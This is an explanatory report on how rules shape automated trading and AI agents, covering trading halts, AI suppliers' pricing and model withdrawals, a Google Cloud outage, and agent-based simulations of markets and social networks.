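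Reopening auctions then led to further halts. On NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists most of the funds, the auction could set a price only within a fixed range, called a collar. If the price needed to match buyers with sellers lay outside the collar, many orders remained unfilled and could push the price immediately back to its limit. On that exchange, 79 securities halted at least five times each and accounted for 552 halts. Eric Noll, the head of a brokerage, told an SEC committee that market makers often stayed out of these auctions, according to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*. With fewer buyers in the auction, another halt became more likely.

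A separate market-wide circuit breaker stops all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls by 7%. SPY fell by more than that, but the breaker did not trigger because the official index fell by only 5.2%. The index was still using Friday's closing price for every stock that the NYSE had not yet opened.

### Effects on options and futures

The SEC later commissioned the consulting firm Cornerstone Research to study securities linked to the same indices. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds with listed options, 483 groups of options and ten futures contracts. Of the 48 most heavily traded funds, only one paused. Among the others, 89 of 414 did, or about 21%. (The SEC's cover memo describes the 90 funds that paused as the ones that did not, which contradicts Cornerstone's own breakdown.)

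Options on funds whose trading paused spent longer without firm offers to buy or sell than options on other funds, even after Cornerstone excluded the pauses. The halts may have disturbed related markets for longer than the halts lasted, or the same shock may have hit both the funds and their options. Cornerstone called its work exploratory and did not try to separate the two explanations.

Between the two trading halts in IVV, an S&P 500 fund, its bid-ask spread rose to more than 250 times the normal level. Yet while options on IVV were trading, their spreads were about as wide as those of options on SPY and VOO, two other S&P 500 funds. Options traders may have ignored IVV's price and relied on SPY, VOO or the futures, which all follow the same index. A halt should do less damage to other markets when the programs trading in them can get nearly the same information from another source.

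Spreads can also widen without a halt. Trading in SPY never paused that morning, but the average spread on its options was 422 cents in the first half hour, compared with 33 cents in the same half hour over the following days. Attributing every wide spread that morning to the halts would overestimate their effect.

### Changes to the rule

The first amendment after August concerned the reference price at the opening. If a fund had no opening trade, the rule used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. When the only offers are to buy at $60 and to sell at $110, the midpoint is $85, and a 10% band runs from $76.50 to $93.50. A fund worth $100 then cannot trade at that value, and trading can halt even though the fund's value has not changed. The exchanges proposed using the previous day's closing price instead. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis indicating that this would remove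 80–90% of such halts.

Reopening after a halt was harder to fix. Exchanges had different procedures for ending a halt, and ICI, the fund industry's trade association, argued for a uniform process. One participant in the NYSE's interviews asked for a "liquidity-based halt", which would end when enough buyers and sellers had returned instead of after a fixed time. NYSE Arca widened its collars and began extending halts automatically when many orders remained unmatched. In 2017 the SEC approved a similar procedure for all exchanges, and in 2019 it approved ending the doubled bands in the first 15 minutes of trading.

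Longer halts have a drawback when securities depend on one another. Keeping a company's shares closed until buyers return makes the auction price more reliable, but programs that value funds holding those shares must wait longer for that price. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but expect greater confidence in the reopening price to outweigh it.

### China's four days with a circuit breaker

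China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. If the CSI 300 index of large companies rose or fell by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and at 7% it stopped for the rest of the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day, as weak manufacturing figures led to heavy selling (The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reported the suspension that day). It reached both again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day.

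Critics argued that the rule had sped up the selling it was meant to calm. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Suppose the index is down 4.5%, and an investor wants to sell before the end of the day. Selling everything at once costs 0.5% more than selling gradually. If trading halts first, the investor expects to get 2% less afterward. Selling at once is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a halt is above 25%. Every investor who does so pushes the index closer to the 5% fall that triggers a halt, which makes a halt more likely and gives others a reason to do the same.

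China's two thresholds strengthened this incentive. When trading resumed after the first halt, the index needed to fall only two more percentage points for the market to close until the next day, and on both days it did so within minutes. Buyers also had a reason to wait, since anyone who bought just before the market closed could not sell that day.

By itself, the speed of the second fall is weak evidence for the magnet effect. An index usually comes close to a threshold because investors are already selling, and the bad news might have caused the same fall without the rule. After the circuit breaker was suspended, the Shanghai Composite fell by more than 5% on 11 January and by more than 6% on 26 January. Falls of this size therefore did not require a circuit breaker, though it may still have made the earlier ones faster.

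The American evidence is also mixed. Market makers told the NYSE's interviewers that they held back on 24 August 2015 partly because they feared a market-wide halt, which might have forced them to keep their holdings for longer than expected. This was a lack of buyers more than a rush of sellers, but either can speed up a fall. But SPY fell past the 7% mark that morning and recovered within minutes. This is an imperfect test, because traders who followed the official index would have thought the halt was further away.

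The American bands narrowed at 9:45, a fixed time unrelated to news, which could have provided a better test. If nearby limits speed up selling, then on ordinary days, falling shares suddenly close to their lower limit should have attracted more sell orders after 9:45 than similar shares still far from it.

Individual investors did most of the trading in China, so its experience with halts is better evidence about people than about algorithms. A person who hears that the market may close can sell out of fear of being trapped. A fixed-rule program reacts to an approaching halt only if its owner has included the halt in its instructions. The selling program of 2010, for example, would have continued to sell 9% of the volume however close a halt was. It could still have brought a halt closer, because panic among other traders would have raised the volume and therefore its sales. Market-wide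 halts are probably too rare for a learning agent to adapt to them. LLM agents could anticipate a halt much as people do, so anyone who proposes fitting AI agents with circuit breakers cannot assume that the agents will ignore an approaching halt.

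## Prices, quotas and withdrawals imposed by AI and cloud suppliers

An agent that answers a dentist's email and an agent that tests a bank's software never interact, but if they run on the same model, they depend on the same supplier. Heavy use by one leaves less computing capacity for the other, and a new price or a faulty update affects both at once. Most of the agents in this section are LLM agents, but the last case, an outage at Google Cloud, concerns ordinary servers that follow fixed rules. Published figures show how much text each model processes, but rarely which agents sent it or why their operators changed models.

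### Flat subscriptions and agents that run all day

OpenClaw is a free program that connects a language model to a user's messages, files and browser so that the model can work unattended. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. Many people ran it on Anthropic's Claude models through subscriptions that cost $20 to $200 a month. Developers using Anthropic's programming interface (API) paid by the *token*, a word or piece of a word. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 per million tokens it read and $15 per million it wrote.

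The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) put the number of running OpenClaw copies at more than 135,000. It estimated that one copy working for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of tokens at API prices. Analysts cited in the article said heavy users paid less than a fifth as much for their subscriptions as their usage would have cost at API prices.

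On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover OpenClaw and said it would extend the rule to other third-party agent tools. Users could still run these tools on Claude if they paid by the token. Anthropic offered subscribers a credit worth one month's fee and discounts of up to 30% on prepaid usage.

Anthropic's main reason was capacity. It told customers in an email that the tools put "an outsized strain on our systems", as quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026). It had already introduced stricter limits for busy periods, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), so heavy agents were affecting people who only wanted to chat.

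The second reason was technical. An agent usually resends its instructions and the whole conversation to the model at every step. If the beginning is unchanged, the supplier can reuse text it has already processed, a technique called *prompt caching*. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's own programming agent, Claude Code, said that third-party tools bypassed this saving (VentureBeat, 2026). A later price list in *Anthropic*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, gives Claude Opus 5.5 a price of $4 per million tokens of new input and $0.20 per million tokens from the cache. At those prices, rereading a 100,000-token conversation costs 40 cents without caching and 2 cents with it.

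Steinberger replied that Anthropic had copied popular features into its own closed tool and then locked out open source. He had joined OpenAI in February, so both sides had a commercial interest. He and the investor Dave Morin had tried to dissuade Anthropic and, by his account, won only a week's delay.

The rule's design gives this criticism some support. The subscription covered Claude Code no matter how heavily a customer used it, but OpenClaw users lost the flat rate even if their agents ran once a day. The rule depended on who had made the tool, much as Canada's message fee exempted registered market makers but not others who did the same work. A limit on uncached tokens would have targeted the strain more directly, much as Oslo's exchange based its exemption on useful conduct.

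### What a metered price changes

Under a flat fee, an operator pays nothing extra for another run until it reaches a usage limit. Suppose an agent checks for new orders, and the first check of the day is worth $1.00 to the operator, the second 99 cents, the third 98 cents and so on. With a flat fee, the operator runs the agent 100 times. At 50 cents a run, only about the first 50 checks are worth running, and at $2 none are. The Next Web gives estimates of $0.50 to $2 per task for OpenClaw under the new billing, so operators with similar tasks could have reacted very differently.

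Besides running the agent less often, an operator can choose a cheaper model, change supplier or stop using the agent. A task that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 10,000 costs 75 cents on Sonnet 4.6. On Luna, the cheapest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, it would cost about 5 cents at the prices reported in Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). But models need different numbers of tokens for the same work. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of model use, reports that the cheap Chinese model GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens, compared with 16,000 for GPT-5.5, which cancels part of GLM-5.2's price advantage.

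When one supplier starts charging by the token, operators who leave it can force a flat-fee rival to change its terms too. Suppose the rival has 100 subscribers who pay $20 each. Ninety-five use $5 worth of computing and five use $200 worth, so the rival earns $2,000 and spends $1,475. If five more heavy users arrive from the first supplier, the rival earns $2,100 and spends $2,475. It then has to raise its fee, tighten its limits or start charging by usage.

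Other suppliers charge in similar ways. Forrester's *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* reports that OpenAI combines subscriptions with usage credits, that Google counts the computing each request needs rather than the number of requests, and that Cohere has long charged by usage. These similarities fit the example, but all these companies face the same costs and could have adopted metered pricing independently.

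### The change that Anthropic paused

On 13 May, Anthropic announced a compromise that would start on 15 June. Subscribers would be able to use third-party agents again, but only with a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, which agents would spend at API prices. Unused credit would expire each month. Once the credit ran out, the agent would stop unless its owner had agreed to pay for more.

The developer Theo Browne told users of several affected tools that their usage had been cut 25-fold. Zed (2026), a company whose code editor can run Claude agents, estimated that subscriptions had given such users 15 to 30 times as much usage as the same money would buy at API prices. It listed alternatives for them, including other suppliers, other agents, models on their own computers, and Anthropic's own program inside Zed's editor. The last option would have kept the old subscription limits, so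 some of the usage could have moved there, outside the new billing.

Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that third-party apps still draw on subscription limits, as does OpenClaw's documentation. But Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* found in July that another agent tool, Pi, warned its users that Anthropic would bill them per token. This may be because OpenClaw works through a copy of Claude Code on the user's computer, while Pi logs in to the subscription directly.

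The pause makes the plan's effect hard to study. Anyone who switched suppliers in May reacted to a rule that never took effect, and comparing usage just before and just after 15 June would miss them.

### How much use responds to price

Nobody appears to have published figures on what OpenClaw's users did after 4 April. Axios reported that some were exploring models they could run themselves, but did not say how many.

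The best public data on model use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models and charges by the token. Use was already shifting towards cheaper models before Anthropic's rule. In the week of 23 to 29 March, use of Chinese models rose by 34% to 9.9 trillion tokens, while use of American models rose by 2% to 3.0 trillion (Li, 2026, *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week*). Further growth in April would therefore be weak evidence of the rule's effect. OpenRouter's figures also leave out Claude subscriptions, so an OpenClaw user who moved from a subscription to OpenRouter would look like new demand.

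The price *elasticity* of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a short-run elasticity just above 1, based on daily price differences between companies that host the same model. Some of that response comes from customers switching hosts, so total use probably responds less. *State of AI* (2026) compared different models on OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. More expensive models tend to be better, which hides some of the effect of price.

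A temporary discount in the summer of 2026 gives a more direct measurement. It covered two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and the mid-range Terra, but not the most powerful version, Sol. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use before and during the discount:

| Model | Discounted | Use during the discount, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | yes | 13.8 times |
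| Terra | yes | 5.6 times |
| Sol | no | 1.11 times |

Luna and Terra's combined share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Use of other companies' models also grew slightly, so the discount seems to have created new use more than it diverted existing use. Luna and Terra's relative growth was large partly because both models were only weeks old and had almost no use at the start. OpenAI also cut the two models' list prices that summer, Luna's by about 80% and Terra's by 20%, which may have added to the growth.

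Use did not fall back when the discount ended. Total tokens were even higher afterwards, but OpenRouter (2026) attributes this mostly to a few very large users. A few operators can therefore drive the averages, as they did among the bots on Arbitrum. An operator that has built an agent around one model also has a reason to stay with it. Demirer and colleagues found that even among firms using several models, most relied on one for more than 90% of their use.

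These estimates are hard to apply to the April rule because they measure changes from one price per token to another, mostly decreases. For a subscriber below the usage limit, the price of another run rose from zero, so the increase cannot be expressed as a percentage.

### Two models disappear for 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

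When a supplier withdraws a model, the effect on an agent that uses it depends on how the agent is set up. If its program names only one exact model, the request fails and the agent stops until someone edits the settings. If the operator has listed a *fallback*, the program tries the next model on the list. If the program uses a general name such as "opus", whoever maintains that name can point it to a different model, perhaps without the operator noticing.

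Little is known about how often each of these happened in June. Two news articles, devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* and Marktechpost (2026), reported that requests for Fable 5 returned errors, and both suggested switching to Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available. Anthropic's statement does not mention automatic switching. While Fable 5 was available, a safeguard passed some sensitive requests to Opus 4.8, but that is not evidence that Anthropic redirected all requests after the withdrawal.

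Usage data from OpenRouter show the overall movement. *Quantitative Analysis* gives the shares below, and the token figures for the first and third weeks are calculated from those shares and the paper's rounded totals.

| Week in June | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens, trillions | GLM-5.2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | about 4.6 | 0% |
| 9–15 | 20.7% | 5.95 | 0% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | about 5.7 | 4.7% |
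| 23–29 | 17.6% | 5.63 | 6.7% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of what Anthropic lost. The timing suggests that GLM was not simply a replacement for what was withdrawn. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, four days after the withdrawal, and a strong, cheap model would have attracted users anyway. Automatic fallbacks act within seconds, but use of the older GLM-5.1 stayed below its usual 63 billion tokens a day from 13 to 15 June. It jumped to 231 billion on the day Z.ai announced the new version. *Quantitative Analysis* says it cannot determine whether software or people made that switch.

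The gain was also somewhat smaller than it looks. *Quantitative Analysis* describes the last column as the share of all GLM models, but its daily figures match GLM-5.2 alone. GLM-5.1 already had nearly 2% of the traffic in early June, so the family gained between five and six percentage points.

Use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter fell by only about 5% from the week of the release to the end of June and remained well above its level before Fable 5. Many operators may have moved to Opus 4.8, which would not change Anthropic's total. This would fit Demirer and colleagues' earlier finding that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly took use from older ones. It is also possible that few agents had come to depend on a model that had existed for three days. OpenRouter's data do not cover customers who buy directly from Anthropic, so a larger shift could have occurred among them.

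The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to its notice in Willison (2026), but Fable 5 now passed some coding tasks to Opus 4.8. *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026) reported that Anthropic also planned to limit Fable 5 to customers who paid by usage, starting on 8 July. An operator that switched back on 1 July therefore faced another price change a week later.

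A withdrawal can also overload another model if many agents use it as their fallback. Suppose one model handles 40,000 requests a minute and another handles 60,000, with a total capacity of 90,000. If the first is withdrawn and every agent switches to the second, 10,000 requests a minute fail, and the agents that sent them try again. Nobody has documented such an overload in June 2026, but retries slowed the recovery from a Google Cloud outage in June 2025.

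### One faulty policy in every region

Google Cloud rents out computing power and software, including the AI service Vertex AI. Before Google Cloud carries out a request, a system called Service Control checks the customer's permissions and quota. Google runs this system separately in each region so that a fault in one region doesn't spread to others.

Google had recently added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. It released the software region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a certain type of policy arrived, and none did during the rollout. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June 2025, such a policy was inserted with fields left blank by mistake. According to Google's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), the database copied the policy worldwide within seconds because Google manages quotas globally. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed,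 restarted and crashed again.

The regions failed together because they ran the same program and received the same data, without needing to affect one another. The small model at the start does not include this form of coupling. Staging had protected Google against faults in new software but not against faults in new rules. According to the report, the missing safeguard was a *feature flag*, a switch that turns on new code for a few projects at a time. Introducing the policy in one region first would also have limited the damage, though customers would have had different quotas in different places for a while.

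More than 50 services failed, including Vertex AI, according to BTW Media. BTW Media wrote in a later analysis that programs already running on Google's machines mostly continued, but their owners could not easily change or enlarge them. Google restored service by bypassing the faulty quota checks. Most regions recovered within two hours, but us-central1, a large region in Iowa, took longer because its servers all restarted at about the same time and overloaded the database that holds the policies.

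### Why retries should be random

The servers lacked what engineers call *randomised exponential backoff*, as besthub.dev notes in its summary of Google's findings. With this method, a program that fails waits before trying again, doubles the maximum wait after each further failure, and picks the actual wait at random. After the k-th failure, the wait is

a random time between 0 and 2ᵏ seconds

usually with an upper limit.

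Suppose 1,000 servers restart together and all query a database that can answer 100 requests per second but answers none when more arrive. If every server retries after exactly ten seconds, all 1,000 requests fail again, and this repeats indefinitely. Doubling the wait without adding randomness does not help, because the servers still all retry at the same moment.

With random waits, the servers spread their first retries over two seconds, or about 500 per second, which is still too many. The next two rounds bring roughly 250 and then 125 per second. In the fourth round, the retries are spread over 16 seconds, or about 62 per second, which the database can handle. Some servers wait a long time, but all of them recover sooner than if they had all retried immediately.

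Google's report documents this behaviour among its own servers. It is not known how customers' AI agents reacted to the errors they received that day. LLM agents could make the problem worse because they may retry at two levels. If the software that sends a request tries three times before it reports a failure, and the agent then repeats the step twice, one failed step produces nine requests.

Google can program all its own servers to wait before retrying, but an AI supplier doesn't control the agents its customers write. An agent that retries constantly while the others wait is more likely to get the next free place, so each operator has a reason to shorten its delays, much as each arbitrage bot gains from sending one more attempt. A supplier can remove that advantage by telling each agent how long to wait and rejecting any request that arrives earlier.

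## Forecasting a rule change with simulated agents

Most rule-setters in the cases so far learned what a rule did only after imposing it. A simulation lets them try the rule on artificial agents first. In an *agent-based model*, many individual agents act by stated rules, and the modeller observes the overall result instead of assuming it. Every agent in this section is simulated, so we know what kind of software it is. The older models imitate dealers and trading programs that follow fixed rules or learn in simple ways, while the recent ones use LLM agents. The uncertainty is how closely any of these agents resemble the population that a real rule would affect.

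### Nasdaq's move to one-cent price steps

Share prices on Nasdaq, an American stock market, used to move in fractions of a dollar. In 1997 the smallest step, called the *tick size*, fell from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth, or 6.25 cents. In March 2001 Nasdaq began lowering it to one cent. Market professionals generally expected smaller steps to narrow the bid-ask spread, because dealers could outbid one another by smaller amounts. Bonabeau explains in *Agent-Based Modeling* (2002) that Nasdaq examined such changes carefully because it stood to lose a great deal if investors and dealers reacted badly.

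The company BiosGroup built an agent-based model for Nasdaq between about 1998 and 2001. *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin, 2012), written by one of the model's developers, describes how it works. The model covers a single share whose true value changes at random. Investors receive an inaccurate signal of that value. Some compare the signal with the market price, while others mainly follow recent price movements. Dealers post prices at which they will buy and sell, and infer the share's value from the orders they receive. Some dealers have fixed strategies and others learn theirs, in some cases by Q-learning. When a dealer or investor goes bankrupt, one with a new strategy replaces it.

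Nasdaq supplied records that identified the dealers in each trade, which outsiders rarely see. BiosGroup first matched the model to overall statistics, such as the sizes of trades, and then tried to imitate individual dealers. Fairly simple strategies reproduced some dealers' behaviour with a precision of 60–70%.

The forecasts centred on what BiosGroup called *parasitic* strategies. *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction* (Outkin, 2019) describes a parasite as a trader that beats the best current offer by one small step and otherwise contributes little to trading. Suppose a dealer offers to buy at $20.00, and the price is equally likely to rise or fall by about 6 cents. With one-cent steps, a parasite can buy ahead of the dealer by bidding $20.01. If the price rises, it gains about 5 cents a share. If the price falls, it sells to the dealer at $20.00 and loses 1 cent, so it gains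 about 2 cents on average. With steps of a sixteenth of a dollar, it would have to bid $20.0625, so it would gain nothing if the price rose and lose 6.25 cents if it fell.

The dealer in this example ends up buying mainly when the price is about to drop. It can protect itself by offering worse prices or smaller amounts, but its offers then reveal less about what the share is worth. The professionals left this effect out of their argument for smaller steps. In simulations with many parasites, the market price strayed further from the true value as the steps became smaller.

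BiosGroup made six main forecasts. The table lists them alongside the evidence Outkin gave in 2012, much of it from a study by Nasdaq's own economists.

| Forecast | Evidence after the change |
|---|---|
| Prices reflect the true value less accurately | Strong but indirect support |
| Dealers switch strategies abruptly | Clear support |
| Some spreads occur much more often than others | Prices on offer clustered at certain values |
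| Parasitic strategies become more effective | Traders stepped ahead of customers' orders more often |
| The effect on investors' wealth is unclear | Not all types of investor benefited |
| Trading volume rises by 15% to 600% | None given |

In *Validation*, a chapter of their book on the model, Darley and Outkin (2007) compared the forecasts with the actual results. By Outkin's count in 2019, five of the six forecasts came true.

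That score overstates the model's accuracy. The range for trading volume was too wide to have been much use even if correct, and an "unclear" effect on wealth is hard to refute. BiosGroup had already seen dealers switch strategies abruptly in the 1997 trading records, so it was partly predicting a repeat. The developers also graded their own forecasts. The forecast about parasites is the most impressive, because it described a specific behaviour and explained why smaller steps would make it profitable.

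The list also omits the forecast that would have mattered most to investors. Bonabeau reported that smaller steps could widen the bid-ask spread in the simulation, which surprised people because the step sets a lower limit on the spread. Many studies of American share markets, however, have found that smaller steps lowered spreads and trading costs. Some also found that prices became more accurate, which casts doubt on the first row of the table. The simulation seems to have reproduced a real indirect effect but made it too strong relative to the direct one.

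In the 1990s, Nasdaq dealers were accused of colluding because their spreads clustered. The simulated dealers' spreads formed similar clusters without any collusion, so a regulator cannot treat clustering alone as proof of collusion.

Lucas objected that behaviour under an old rule is a poor guide to behaviour under a new one. The model partly avoids this problem because some of its dealers learn, but they can learn only within the market the modeller built. Outkin lists ways real agents can go beyond those limits: they can leave, move to another market, discover a strategy nobody foresaw, set up their own trading venue or lobby the rule-setter.

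### Limits on fast trading

Simulations are particularly useful for events too rare to study in the field. In *Market Stability vs. Market Resilience*, Sandrine Jacob Leal and Mauro Napoletano (2019) simulated a market in which slow and fast traders together produce flash crashes. The slow traders act at set intervals and follow either the share's value or its recent trend. The fast traders act when the price moves enough and cancel orders that no longer look profitable.

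Jacob Leal and Napoletano tested fees for cancelling orders, a minimum time before a trader may cancel, and a tax on trades. Each of these made prices less volatile and crashes less frequent, but the remaining crashes lasted longer. Fast traders help cause the crashes in this model, but they also help prices recover, so a rule that discourages them weakens both effects. A trading halt that took effect before an extreme price move eliminated flash crashes, while one that took effect afterwards lengthened them.

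The studies of the 2012 message fees neither confirm nor refute this, because they measured spreads and depth over periods too short to count crashes. The halts of August 2015 are a better reason for caution about the favourable result for early halts. The American rule also acted before prices could leave a set band, but halts in some securities removed prices that trading programs needed to value others. A model with only one share cannot produce that cascade, however realistic its traders are.

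### The same traders under different rules

LLM agents make such experiments easier to set up, because the modeller can describe a rule in words instead of programming how agents respond to it. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) used LLM agents to isolate the effect of trading rules. Each simulated market had four buyers, who valued one unit of a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers, with costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The most they could gain together was 120 per period, from three trades (100 − 30, 90 − 45 and 70 − 65). The fourth buyer valued the good at less than the fourth seller's cost, so a fourth trade would have reduced the total.

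Chupilkin kept these values and the agents' goals fixed and changed only the trading rule. For each rule, he ran ten five-period markets with each of four models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Trading rule | Share of possible gains achieved | Trades per period | Buyers' share of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submit sealed prices and the market matches them | 88.6% | 2.55 | under half |
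| Traders arrive one by one and accept or post an offer | 71.5% | 2.42 | under half |
| Sellers post prices and buyers choose | 66.5% | 1.52 | 83.7% |
| Buyers post prices and sellers choose | 66.2% | 1.41 | 14.3% |
| Random pairs bargain | 56.4% | 1.91 | about half |

The side that posted prices gave most of the gains away, because it made offers generous enough for the other side to accept. Bargaining produced prices closest to the competitive level but wasted the most gains, because many pairs failed to agree. A rule-setter that judged only by prices would have rated bargaining the best of the five.

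These are averages over the four models, and for some rule changes the direction of the effect differs between models. Replacing bargaining with one-by-one trading raises the gains achieved by 15 percentage points on average, but the gains rise by 48 points with Claude Sonnet and fall by 46 with Gemini. Other comparisons are more robust. Moving from seller-posted prices to central matching raises the gains with every model, by 9 to 32 points. Central matching leaves the agents less to do, which may be why the sign of the effect depends less on the model.

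Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, found a similar dependence in teams of LLM agents that work on shared tasks. They modelled the teams on historical governments. In the structure based on Tang China, a reviewer can send a plan back for revision. This structure was the best for MiniMax M2.5, which completed 88% of tasks, and the worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed 27%. A single Gemini agent completed 64%.

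Each of Chupilkin's markets kept the same rule throughout, so the experiment compares rules but does not show how agents accustomed to one rule respond when it changes. That transition may last for months for pricing agents that have learned to keep prices high, or for bidders still using settings from second-price auctions.

In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg tested changes to a simulated social media platform where LLM agents could post, repost and follow each other. Without any special algorithm, the platform developed political echo chambers, a small elite that received most of the attention, and an advantage for polarised voices. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six proposed remedies, which brought modest improvements and in some cases made matters worse. A chronological feed, for example, spread attention more evenly but amplified extreme content.

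Their explanation is a feedback loop between reposting and following. Agents repost what provokes a reaction, others discover new accounts through these reposts, and the resulting network determines what everyone sees next. A change to the feed affects only one part of this loop. The result is a reason not to judge a remedy by its direct effect, but it does not show how large the effect would be on a real platform, because the simulated users are language models playing people.

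### From one agent to a population

Simulating a population of LLM agents takes a lot of computation, and the result may hold only for that population. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tried to derive the group's behaviour from measurements of a single agent. Their agents run on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each agent is told how many of the accounts it follows have already shared a political post, then decides whether to share it too.

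Baumann and Starnini asked the model the same question 200 times for each combination of m accounts that had shared out of k followed. The proportion of "yes" answers gives f(m, k), the chance that an agent shares on that occasion. In the simulation, an agent that declines gets another chance whenever one more of its contacts shares. The chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is therefore

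F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × ... × [1 − f(m, k)]

If an agent that hasn't yet shared has a 10% chance of sharing after one contact shares, 20% after a second and 40% after a third, the probability that it has shared by the third is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 57%.

The next step goes from one agent to the network. Let s be the share of agents that start the cascade and q the chance that a given contact ends up sharing. Then

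q = s + (1 − s) × A(q)

where A(q) averages F over agents whose other contacts each share with probability q. Starting from q = 0 and applying the equation repeatedly traces the cascade until it stops. In some networks, a slight increase in s removes the low stopping point, and the cascade jumps to most of the population, as in Granovetter's riot.

The predictions closely matched full simulations of 1,000 LLM agents on three kinds of network, including the points at which cascades tipped. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, so the measurement captured nearly everything that could influence them, and a close match was largely guaranteed. The prediction fails easily when the measurement leaves something out, which is the more informative finding.

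An agent that saw two of its ten contacts share a post had at most a 1% chance of sharing it. When an agent saw 20 of its 100 contacts share a post, the chance was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Threshold models often assume that people respond to the fraction of their contacts who have acted, which is the same in both cases. When Baumann and Starnini replaced the detailed measurements with an average curve based on the fraction alone, the predictions became much worse.

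The direction of the error varied between posts, so a rule-setter could not correct for it with a standard adjustment. For three of the four posts, the average curve made cascades spread too easily. But in a sparse network, it did not reproduce a cascade in which a post on gun rights spread from about 1.6% of agents to 73%. Agents shared that post 82% of the time when one of their three contacts had shared it, compared with 45% on the average curve.

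Measurement errors also matter most near a tipping point. The analysis contains an amplification factor of the same form as the 1/(1 − b) in the small model of coupling, where b is the coupling strength, and this factor becomes very large just before a cascade tips. A platform therefore needs the most precise data to predict whether something will spread at all, which is what it most wants to know.

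Precise measurement took about two million queries per post to cover agents with up to 155 contacts. The study used one model and one prompt, and deployed agents have memories, different instructions and access to much more information. Still, the method suits some rule changes well. For example, a platform planning to hide the number of shares could measure one agent's response with the number shown and with it hidden, then calculate the effect on the network. Baumann and Starnini suggest this use but did not test it.

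The calculation also requires a map of who interacts with whom. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents with response patterns taken from four language models. Pairs of agents tried to choose the same one of two words, and most populations eventually settled on one. For two word pairs with GPT-4o, the population settled on one word when any two agents could meet, and on the other when each agent had only four contacts.

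The network also determined how many stubborn agents were needed to overturn an established word. In the most unequal network, 3% were enough if they were the best-connected agents, compared with 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they were the least connected. A forecast that assumes random mixing could therefore badly overestimate how stable a population is.

### Why small steps can mislead

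A cautious rule-setter might skip the simulation, change a fee slightly and extrapolate from the result. This works if agents respond smoothly. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a theory of smooth response on groups of 20 agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Qian preregistered the study, publishing the predictions and the rules for judging them before running the experiment.

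The agents repeatedly chose one of 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. A bonus rewarded position 0, a rule-setter's target. A competing reward was highest at position 12, and agents also earned a little for choosing the same position as their neighbours. According to the theory, the group's average distance from the target should fall gradually as the bonus rises. The table shows the average distance over eight runs of each combination.

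| Bonus at the target | Competing reward of 3 | Competing reward of 8.4 | Competing reward of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

Whenever the bonus exceeded the highest competing reward, every agent in every run ended up at the target. Otherwise, nearly all groups gathered at or near position 12. The theory assumes that agents stay spread out. They never did, so the experiment could not test the theory's formula.

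Near the boundary, the outcome depended on chance. With a bonus of 6 and a competing reward of 8.4, seven groups settled between positions 10 and 15 and one settled almost exactly at the target, although the conditions were identical. The average of 10.6 does not show this split. Small random differences in the agents' first choices were probably enough to cause it, because agents gained from staying together.

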